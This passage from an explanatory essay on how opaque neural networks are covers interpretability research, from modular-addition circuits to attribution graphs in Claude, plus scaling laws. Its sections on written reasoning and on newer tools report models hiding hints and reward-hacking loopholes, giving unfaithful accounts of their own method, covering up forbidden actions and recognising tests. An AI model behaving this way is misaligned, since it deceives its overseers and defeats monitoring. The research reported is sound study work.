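Here $w = 2\pi k/113$, where the frequency $k$ is the number of full turns that fit into the 113 numbers. The network then gives each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, only the right answer reaches this maximum.

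With a single frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than some wrong answers. For 100 + 50 and a frequency of 14, the right answer, 37, scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998. The two answers are 8 steps apart, and each step is 14/113 of a turn, so the 8 steps add up to 112/113 of a turn, which is almost a full turn. The trained network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. If all five count equally, 37 totals 5 and 45 totals only about 1.4, because 45 scores low on some of the other frequencies.

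An explanation like this could match the network's outputs and still be false, so Nanda and colleagues tested it by changing the network's insides. They replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of one frequency. The loss rose by only 3 per cent and the accuracy stayed the same. Removing any of the five frequencies from the final scores made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else from the scores lowered the loss by 70 per cent. The five frequencies alone therefore did the task better than the full network, and what the explanation left out was mostly unhelpful.

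This network is about 500 times as large as the 432-weight network that the Alignment Research Center has only partly explained. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the Center sets a stricter standard for an explanation. Still, it shows how much the difficulty of explaining a network depends on its task. Mathematicians have long known how to add angles, and most of this network's neurons deal with one frequency each, so researchers could study them in separate groups.

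The explanation also partly accounted for grokking, the late jump in performance that Stein and Raidl count among the surprises of training. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would have done at earlier points in training using only its five frequencies. The method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while results on new examples stayed poor. Those results jumped only after the network lost its memorised answers over the next few thousand passes. The researchers could now describe what happened before the jump, but they still couldn't predict when it would come.

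### Pizzas and logarithms

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, calls the addition method described above "the Clock" and reports that many networks with almost the same design tend to use a different one, "the Pizza".

The Pizza uses the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint between 2 and 4. The midpoint between 7 and 11 lies in the direction of 9. All these pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and all their midpoints lie on the line from 3 to 9, which cuts the face in half like a pizza. A network can work out the sum from this line. The method fails for 12 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, where the lines for all the sums cross. Networks often compensate by running several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once, with different frequencies.

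One way to tell the methods apart is to move the two inputs further apart while keeping their sum fixed. The Clock's scores stay the same, while the Pizza's weaken as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues also found that small changes in a network's width or in the strength of its attention (the part that moves information between positions in the input) could switch it abruptly from one method to the other. An explanation of one network is therefore only a hypothesis about another that learned the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the variants share a single, more abstract method, which would make it easier to apply an explanation of one network to another.

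Researchers first analysed networks trained to multiply on a circle of numbers with the same waves that had worked for addition, and the networks seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent disorder to the choice of waves.

For example, on a circle of 7 numbers, the first six powers of 3 leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 when divided by 7, and then the sequence repeats. To multiply 2 by 6, which are the second and third powers, we can add the exponents and look up the fifth power, which is 5. This is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. A slide rule turns multiplication into addition in the same way. Once the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent instead of by size, only a few frequencies stood out and the neurons fell into clear groups. The network had been just as orderly before, so in this case the opacity came from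 the analysts' tools.

### Neurons with several jobs

Large language models have no single task with a known formula, and their neurons are harder to label. One neuron in an older image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activity across several neurons.

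Two neurons can represent three features in this way. Suppose feature A has the pattern (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. If the neurons' activations are (0.5, 0.87), neither number can be interpreted by itself, but together they equal A plus B. This works as long as few features are active at once. If all three are active, they cancel out and the activations are (0, 0).

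Researchers don't know the patterns in advance, so they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find them. It tries to rebuild the original activations $x$ from a long list of candidate patterns $d_i$ by minimising

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_i f_i\, d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and can't be negative. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises using many features at once, with $\lambda$ setting how heavily. Researchers then collect the texts in which each feature is most active and give it a label, such as "Texas" or "words that rhyme with *it*".

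Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, now disputes the need for this. His paper *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in an older model. Cammarata attributes the difference to both better tools and newer models, and thinks that neurons that seem to have several unrelated jobs often have one job that has branched out. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

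Cammarata reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3. If these results hold up, researchers could study networks directly instead of through an imperfect copy. But Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. The 90 per cent figure also depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity one ignores, and Goodfire sells interpretability tools. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, finds the work well thought through but points out that nobody outside the leading companies can check whether it applies to those companies' unpublished models.

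### Following one prompt through Claude

We can know what each feature represents without knowing how the features produce an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They built a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the neurons. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features were active and how strongly each one promoted or suppressed the others.

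For one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed that it worked out the answer, "Austin", in two steps rather than relying only on memory of a similar sentence. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The model also used a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the output was "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

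In a second case, the researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun, and suppressing them at that point changed how the line ended. The researchers had expected the model to select the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, since a language model produces one word at a time.

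Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model never matches the original exactly, so each graph contains "error nodes" for activity that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to that word. The researchers found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their features missed some of the plans.

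### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

The same study looked at how the model calculates 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. The graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the answer at roughly 92. The other worked only on the last digits, using features that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promote answers ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

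When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph showed no sign of carrying, so this wasn't a faithful explanation of how the model did the sum. The model most likely learned the two skills separately. It learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, whereas its way of adding developed during training because it produced correct answers, and nothing in that process required the two to match.

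The model's explanation of its method resembles the reasons people gave, in experiments, for choosing a face they had rejected. With the model, though, researchers could see the actual method, at least in outline, and compare it with the explanation.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it seems to be an easier way to understand them. This reasoning can affect the answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards, but it may still leave out something important.

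In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39 per cent. In another experiment, they trained a model on tasks with a loophole that earned full marks for wrong answers. The model learned to use the loophole almost every time, but in five of six versions of the experiment it mentioned this in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

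A reader of the reasoning would have missed most of these influences. But a model can use a simple hint without working anything out, so it has little need to write about it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found later in 2025 that models leave out much less when a hint is so complicated that they have to work through it in writing. Someone monitoring a model's reasoning would therefore have a better chance of catching a long and difficult scheme than a small bias.

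That reassurance weakens as models learn to do more without writing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons don't measure the same thing as Chen's percentages, so they can't show whether models now mention hints more or less often. They do suggest that the written reasoning covers a shrinking part of the work. (Whether a model's account of itself helps people predict it is a separate question.)

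### The case against taking networks apart

Some researchers think that mechanistic interpretability has the wrong goal. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare it to forecasting the weather by tracking every molecule in the air. Meteorologists study pressure and temperature instead, and psychologists don't explain a decision by listing each neuron's contribution. They argue that a large network is also a complex system, with many weak connections, and that its behaviour may not come from steps that people can understand.

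They also argue that a short explanation is unlikely because of the models' size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while people want an explanation of perhaps a paragraph, less than a kilobyte. If so short an explanation existed, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same job, as with the addition network, where a sum of five cosines can replace about 226,000 weights. This is a good reason not to expect a one-paragraph account of everything a chatbot does, but few people need one. Doctors understand a good deal about the body, but that knowledge fills a large library, and they consult the part that concerns their patient. An attribution graph similarly deals with one prompt.

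Their point about rare cases is harder to answer. A model needs much of its complexity for situations in which no simple rule works. A summary leaves these situations out first, and accidents tend to happen in them. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months studying one behaviour of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of components that seemed responsible for it. Those components did worse when the researchers slightly changed the format of the task, so other parts of the model must have been involved.

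Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a long list of disappointments. Heatmaps barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values, so the maps can't have shown much of what the network had learned. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tested it on other texts. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and DeepMind made them a lower priority in March 2025. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude from these results that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

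That was too harsh even in May 2025. In the Dallas experiment, published two months earlier, researchers had predicted what would happen when they changed the model's internal activity. Still, it's fair to say that such findings had not yet made a commercial model safer. Hendrycks and Hiscott also want to study the inside of networks. They recommend representation engineering, which looks at broad patterns of activity, much as one might study air pressure instead of molecules. Researchers find a pattern that corresponds to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken it.

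### From full accounts to useful ones

The two best-known teams in the field have since moved some way towards the sceptics. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from completely reverse-engineering networks to solving particular safety problems, trying the simplest methods first. Neel Nanda, who had worked out how the addition network adds, co-wrote the paper. A year later, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to fully understand a model's mechanisms towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months.

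Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Investigators need to find out why, which requires an explanation of one incident. Showing that a model will *never* do such things might require understanding nearly all of the model, which is much further off.

One of the newer tools, the natural language autoencoder, translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more information the description must have carried. During safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions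 sometimes indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although it had written nothing of the kind.

This is useful, but the training rewards any description that lets the second copy rebuild the numbers, whether or not the description is true. A description could give the right information in a misleading form, or include invented details that don't make the reconstruction less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings by other methods. Anthropic already uses tools like this to monitor models in use, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

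Such tools also explain less than the study of the addition network did, because they indicate *what* information is present at some point in a model but not *how* the model computes with it. The Jacobian lens, which shows what concepts a model represents in its middle layers, has the same limitation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) have since made it more reliable, in *Circuits Updates*. Learning that a model had registered a test may be enough for an investigator, but an engineer who wants to be sure that the model would behave the same way outside a test also needs to know how it uses that information.

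### How gray the box is

Researchers now understand some of how large models work, but most of it remains unexplained. They can identify many of a model's features, trace some answers through a few intermediate steps, and change those answers in predictable ways. But they cannot explain in general why a model gives the outputs it does, so large models remain inference-opaque by Søgaard's definition. Beisbart treats opacity as a matter of degree, and on that view these models have become somewhat less opaque.

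No percentage measures how much remains unexplained. The one-quarter figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku is the share of prompts on which researchers learned something worthwhile, even if most of the mechanism stayed hidden. Cammarata's 90 per cent is the share of neurons that seem to have one main job, and somebody could label every neuron in a model without knowing how they work together.

Work on the addition network suggests how researchers could get better evidence. They would pick prompts at random from ordinary use of a current model, before knowing which were easy to explain. They would then replace the relevant parts of the model with their own description of what those parts do, and delete the activity they could not interpret. If the model still gave nearly the same answers, including in rare cases and after changes to the prompt, the description would capture most of what matters. The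 work would also have to be quick enough to repeat for thousands of behaviours, so it could not take months for each one.

A result like that for one large model would show that size alone doesn't make opacity permanent. A steady fall in the share of activity that researchers can't explain would be weaker evidence for the same conclusion. If the share stopped falling, it would be hard to tell whether the networks contained nothing simpler to find or the researchers were using the wrong tools, as they had with multiplication.

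## Whether networks use features and ideas that people cannot grasp

Researchers might also fail to explain a network because it relies on patterns that no person could understand, even though the patterns have a short description. Yampolskiy expects this of very advanced AI. Some existing networks may already rely on such patterns, since they have done well at tasks where specialists saw no useful clues.

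A network may use a feature that nobody has noticed yet, or one that people can pick up but have no word for. Workers who sort newly hatched chicks by sex, for instance, traditionally learned by long practice and found it hard to say what they saw. People can learn both kinds of feature. A network would be incomprehensible only if it used something that people could not learn even with good teaching and tools. But an unlearnable feature looks just like an unnoticed one from the outside, because in both cases the network gets the right answer and specialists can't say how.

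### A patient's sex in the back of the eye

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina from more than 280,000 patients. The network could tell men from women, which ophthalmologists had not known to be possible. Its AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.97. This means that, given one man's photograph and one woman's picked at random, the network had a 97% chance of giving the man's the higher score for "male", compared with 50% for guessing.

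Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated this. Studies in 2021 replicated the effect, but not always at the same size. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reached an AUC of 0.93 with about 176,000 photographs from a British database in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. According to a later review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, their accuracy fell from 86.5 to 78.6 per cent on photographs from elsewhere. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) reached an AUC of only 0.80 with a mixed group of eye patients in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*.

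Heatmaps gave few clues to what the networks had found. Poplin's heatmaps highlighted the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels and the macula, which are most of the visible features in such a picture. Korot's network relied on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision, and Munk's on the optic disc.

Yamashita and colleagues instead started from measurements that ophthalmologists already used. They found that women's retinas had stronger green and blue tones and a more oval disc than men's, and that one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a simple statistical formula combining such measurements predicted sex in young adults with an AUC of 0.78.

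That is close to Munk's result and well short of Poplin's, though the three studies looked at different groups of people. The result doesn't prove that the networks use the same measurements, but it does show that part of the difference between the sexes had merely gone unnoticed. Ophthalmologists had words for the disc and the artery, but little reason to compare them between men and women, since a patient's sex is in the records.

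### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists had generally thought impossible. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. The cue the networks use is hard to find. A network that diagnoses disease could also pick up race and make different mistakes for different groups, without any doctor being able to see why.

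Gichoya and colleagues tested several possible explanations for how the networks recognised patients' race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, diseases and build together gave 0.65. Removing the information about bone density left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. With only a ninth of the image, networks usually did almost as well as with the whole. They still did well on images filtered so heavily that a person could no longer make out any anatomy, and they beat chance on images of only 4 × 4 pixels. Covering the regions that heatmaps highlighted made the networks worse, but the AUC stayed at 0.67 or above. The researchers could not identify any specific cue that the networks relied on.

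Sixteen gray squares show hardly any anatomy, so part of the signal may come from something like overall brightness. William Lotter found some support for this in 2024. In two of the same collections of chest X-rays, the settings used to take and process the images influenced the networks' predictions of race, partly because of biases in the original hospital data. This resembles the case of the network that recognised the weather instead of the tanks.

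Differences in equipment are probably not the whole explanation, since Gichoya's networks also did well when all the images came from one type of machine or one hospital site. The networks may combine many weak cues, some from bodies and some from equipment. If so, there may be no single feature to find, and a full account would be a long list of small differences. In Yampolskiy's terms, that would make the networks hard to explain but not incomprehensible.

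### Right answers from wrong labels

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can learn from patterns that mean nothing to people. They used a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph they picked a class at random, such as "ship" for a photograph of a dog. They then changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the photograph as a ship, and relabelled it "ship". A person would still see a dog with the wrong label.

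"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a network trained from scratch only on photographs that had been faintly changed to make another network misclassify them. Each photograph was labelled with the wrong class that the other network assigned to it. When tested on ordinary photographs with the correct labels, the new network got 63 per cent right, compared with 95 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, the labels moved every class along by one, so that all dogs became "frogs" and all frogs became "horses". Everything a person could see in the training photographs now pointed to the wrong answer, but the new network still got 44 per cent of ordinary photographs right. The faint changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of frogs and horses.

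A network can respond to something so faint by adding up thousands of changes that are each too small for anyone to see. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A feature might add them all up, giving each a weight of either 1 or −1. If every number changes by 0.01 in the direction of its weight, the total moves by about 31. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.6.

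This is the best evidence that networks can classify things by patterns we can't perceive. But people can still understand a pattern they can't see. An engineer can calculate the total for any photograph, and anyone who follows the arithmetic knows why it affects the answer. Engineers can also train networks to ignore such faint patterns, though this makes the networks less accurate. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues found that the patterns were of little use to networks that learned without labels, so their usefulness may depend largely on training with labels.

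### A fondness for owls

Language models can pass on a trait through text that seems to have nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second model, the student, on what was left. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and about 60 per cent of the time after it. Students also picked up harmful tendencies from their teachers in the same way.

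The effect has a fairly simple explanation, even though no reader could find any reference to owls in the numbers. Suppose the teacher and the student each have a single weight $w$, which starts at 1, and that a model's liking for owls is $2w$ while its output on a number task is $3w$. Training the teacher to like owls raises its $w$ to 1.5, which also changes its output on the number task from 3 to 4.5. A student that learns to output 4.5 must raise its own $w$ to 1.5, so its liking for owls rises from 2 to 3. If the student's liking for owls and its output on the number task had depended on different weights, training on the numbers would not have changed its liking for owls.

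Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this for a student and teacher that start with the same weights. In their experiments, the trait usually failed to pass between different base models. The numbers work like a book code, which can be read only with the same edition of the book. So people can't find the trait by reading the data, but they can easily understand both the trait and how it spreads.

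It is less clear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists several models that show it, including GPT-4o and smaller models with public weights. But its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that adds a few new weights and leaves the old ones unchanged. Cloud and colleagues had also produced the effect by ordinary training, in a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

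### Lessons for grandmasters

The most direct way to find out whether people can grasp a network's ideas is to try to teach them those ideas. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so it could have ideas that no human player has had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas and taught some of them to four of the world's best players, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

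The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, the later version being clearly stronger. Choosing these positions favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. For each position, they compared the network's activations along the line of play it chose with those along lines it rejected. They then looked for a pattern of activity that was consistently stronger along the chosen line, and treated it as a candidate for the idea behind that line.

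The next two tests removed most of the candidates. Schut and colleagues first checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same moves as the later one, could learn each idea from examples and apply it to new positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then checked whether the idea was new to people by testing whether they could reconstruct each pattern better from activations in AlphaZero's own games than from those in human games. This removed 27 per cent of the remaining candidates.

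Each grandmaster worked on three or four of the remaining ideas. They first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each idea. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each round |
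|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then pulled it back. The pawn's new position left a weakness that later made it worth giving up the queen. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, and called AlphaZero's detour "clever". Players already knew every element of this plan. AlphaZero differed mostly in how it combined and ranked such elements, since it gives less weight than people do to losing pieces and more to space and active positions.

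The gains are encouraging, but the study was small and had no comparison group of players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may just have learned to expect strange moves. The selection also limits what we can conclude about ideas that people could never learn. Some of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas, or fitted only one position, but the first test would probably also have removed any ideas of AlphaZero's that are very hard to teach.

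### Simpler versions of machine-made proofs

Newer evidence comes from mathematics. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps for $n$ numbers, and many computer scientists believed that no method could lower the exponent. They believed the same about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of $n$ places on a map, which takes about $n^3$ steps with the standard method. In 2026 an internal Anthropic model that was supposed to be working on a cryptography problem found a way to lower both exponents with no human input.

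Anthropic showed the method to two specialists. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, describe how they worked to understand, simplify and strengthen it, with some help from Claude. They replaced one of the model's steps with results that other researchers had already published, and extended the method to a related problem about storing data. Their versions take about $n^{1.9992}$ and $n^{2.9995}$ steps. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, made the argument simpler still by accepting a smaller improvement. At its core is an identity that needs only school algebra:

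$$a_1b_1+a_2b_2=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big[(s_1+a_j)(t_j+b_j)+(s_2-a_j)\,t_j\big]-(s_1+s_2)(t_1+t_2+t_3)$$

Here $a_3$ is 0 and $b_3$ is $-b_1-b_2$, while the $s$ and $t$ values can be any numbers. For example, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be 2 and 3, let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be 4 and 5, and let every $s$ and $t$ be 1. The first six products add up to 29, and subtracting the last product, 6, gives 23, which equals 2 × 4 + 3 × 5. This takes seven multiplications instead of two, but with the right $s$ and $t$ values, each of the first six products can be reused in many other calculations, and enough reuse reduces the total work.

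The identity comes from work Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. The model had found something that leading researchers had missed but that was close to what they already knew.

Something similar happened after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). They too aimed for simplicity rather than the fastest possible algorithm. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own but that ChatGPT had been "invaluable" in working them out.

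These cases count against the idea that people won't be able to understand whatever a very capable AI discovers. However, they concern a few leading experts, several of whom had help from AI. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also left out some slightly faster algorithms because those were much more complicated. And when a model writes a proof for others to check, they can understand every line without knowing what happened inside the network.

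### When the missing evidence is about the world

Emily Sullivan argues that a lack of evidence linking a model to the world often blocks understanding more than opacity does. She compares two equally opaque networks, one that detects skin cancer, where doctors have other evidence to go on, and one that guesses from dating-site photos whether people are gay. The researchers behind the dating-site network suggested that hormones before birth affect the shape of the face. But the network might just as well have picked up on grooming, or on how people like to photograph themselves, and there was little evidence to settle the matter. We therefore learn less from the dating-site network than from the skin cancer one.

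Likewise, somebody who found the exact pattern of pixels that the networks use to predict race from X-rays would still have to find out whether it came from bodies, illness, living conditions or the settings of the machine, and could not do so by studying the networks further. Researchers can now name some differences between men's and women's retinas, but a name like "more oval disc" doesn't explain why the difference exists.

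Sullivan recognises a limit to her argument, which is that people need at least a rough idea of what a network responds to before they can look for evidence about it. A dermatologist knows that the skin cancer network responds to moles. Gichoya and colleagues had no such starting point, so they had to guess one cue after another. In their case, opacity was part of the reason the evidence was missing.

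### How to show that an idea is beyond people

An experiment to find a feature that people cannot learn could test people, teach them and test them again, as the chess study did. Researchers would have to confirm that the network uses the feature, by changing it and checking that the output changes as expected. They would also have to show that the feature is compact and not just a mass of memorised detail. They could show this if a small, untrained network learned the feature from a few hundred examples and applied it to new cases.

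People would then need a fair chance to learn it, with months of practice, feedback on every answer, computers to measure and magnify details the eye misses, and explanations from the best available teachers, including AI. A second group would have equally long lessons on a feature of similar complexity that other people have already learned, to check that the teaching works. A third would practise without lessons. If the first group did no better on new cases than the third, while the second group and the small network succeeded, that would be evidence of an idea that people cannot grasp.

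The test should count people as understanding a feature if they can say what the computer measures and how the network's answer would change if the measurement were different, even if they cannot recognise the feature by eye. People who clearly fail the test might still be able to grasp the feature if someone later finds a better way to present it. The network that multiplied, for example, seemed disorderly until researchers reordered the numbers. Repeated failures with very different teaching methods would be stronger evidence that people cannot grasp a feature.

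Schut and colleagues report one lesson that seems to have failed. It was about valuing space above material, and the grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed it in a later one. The grandmaster had seen only four examples.

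## Whether a network can be predicted without being explained

People can forecast some things about networks that nobody understands, and some systems are unpredictable even though people understand them completely. Still, people often want to understand a network so that they can predict what it will do, and many writers assume that they can't predict it otherwise. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that people can't predict opaque systems as reliably as other systems. In their example, a security service's opaque threat-detection program flags someone who is unarmed. Users who don't know what causes such mistakes can't keep the program out of the situations where it makes them, which is a good reason to want an explanation.

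### An example of each combination

| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Explained | The answers of the network that adds on a circle of 113 numbers | The position of a double pendulum after a few seconds |
| Not explained | The final training loss of a large language model | Which version of an easy question a language model will get wrong |

Anyone who knows the addition network's method can predict that it will answer 90 + 80 with 57, because 170 is 57 more than 113. They can also predict that removing one of its five frequencies will make it perform worse, which they could not learn from a list of its past answers.

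A double pendulum is a rod that hangs from a pivot, with a second rod hanging from its lower end. Newton's laws explain its motion, and a physics student can write down the equations. Yet if it swings hard enough, a small error in measuring its starting position grows roughly exponentially:

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the error at the start, $\delta(t)$ is the error after $t$ seconds, and $\lambda$ depends on the pendulum and how hard it swings. Suppose $\lambda$ is 2.3 per second, so the error grows tenfold every second. An error of 0.1 degrees becomes 1 degree after one second, 10 after two and 100 after three, when the forecast is useless. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only three seconds. We can still predict from the same laws that friction will eventually leave the pendulum hanging straight down, so whether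 the pendulum counts as predictable depends on what we want to know about it.

The example in the last cell comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 language models four versions of the same spatial puzzle. The researchers had checked by hand that all four versions followed the same logic. On one version, the models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, and 15 of the models failed it. On the other three combined, they gave 11 wrong answers in 324 tries, and nothing in those results would have led anyone to expect the failures on the remaining version.

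### Forecasting the loss

The remaining cell concerns training. A language model's loss measures how improbable, on average, it finds the word fragment that actually comes next. Researchers have found that in well-run training the loss falls along a regular curve as they use more computing, a pattern they call a scaling law:

$$L(C) = a\,C^{-b} + c$$

$C$ is the amount of computing, and $c$ is the loss that would remain however large $C$ was. Fitting the curve to small training runs gives $a$, $b$ and $c$.

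Suppose three small training runs, each using ten times as much computation as the one before, end with losses of 2, 1.8 and 1.64 bits. The second drop is four fifths of the first. If each later drop is also four fifths of the one before, the loss will approach 1 bit, and a run using 10,000 times as much computation as the largest of the three should end at $1 + 0.8^6$, or about 1.26 bits.

OpenAI made such a forecast for GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, researchers fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They made the forecast soon after the main run began, without using its partial results, and it was very close to the final loss. They didn't need to know what any individual neuron does, just as an insurer can forecast how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones.

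A scaling law is only an observed regularity. Nobody can use it to predict when it will stop holding, and a change in the data or the training method can require fitting a new curve.

### Why the loss doesn't predict abilities

The loss is an average over all sorts of text, so a large change in one ability can barely affect it. Suppose one word fragment in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If the probability a model gives to each right answer rises from 1/64 to 1/2, its loss on each of those fragments falls by 5 bits. The average loss falls by only 0.0005 bits, although the model has gone from very poor at arithmetic to passable.

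In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had, and called them emergent. On a test of short sums, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, when scores jumped. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such jumps by extrapolating from the smaller models.

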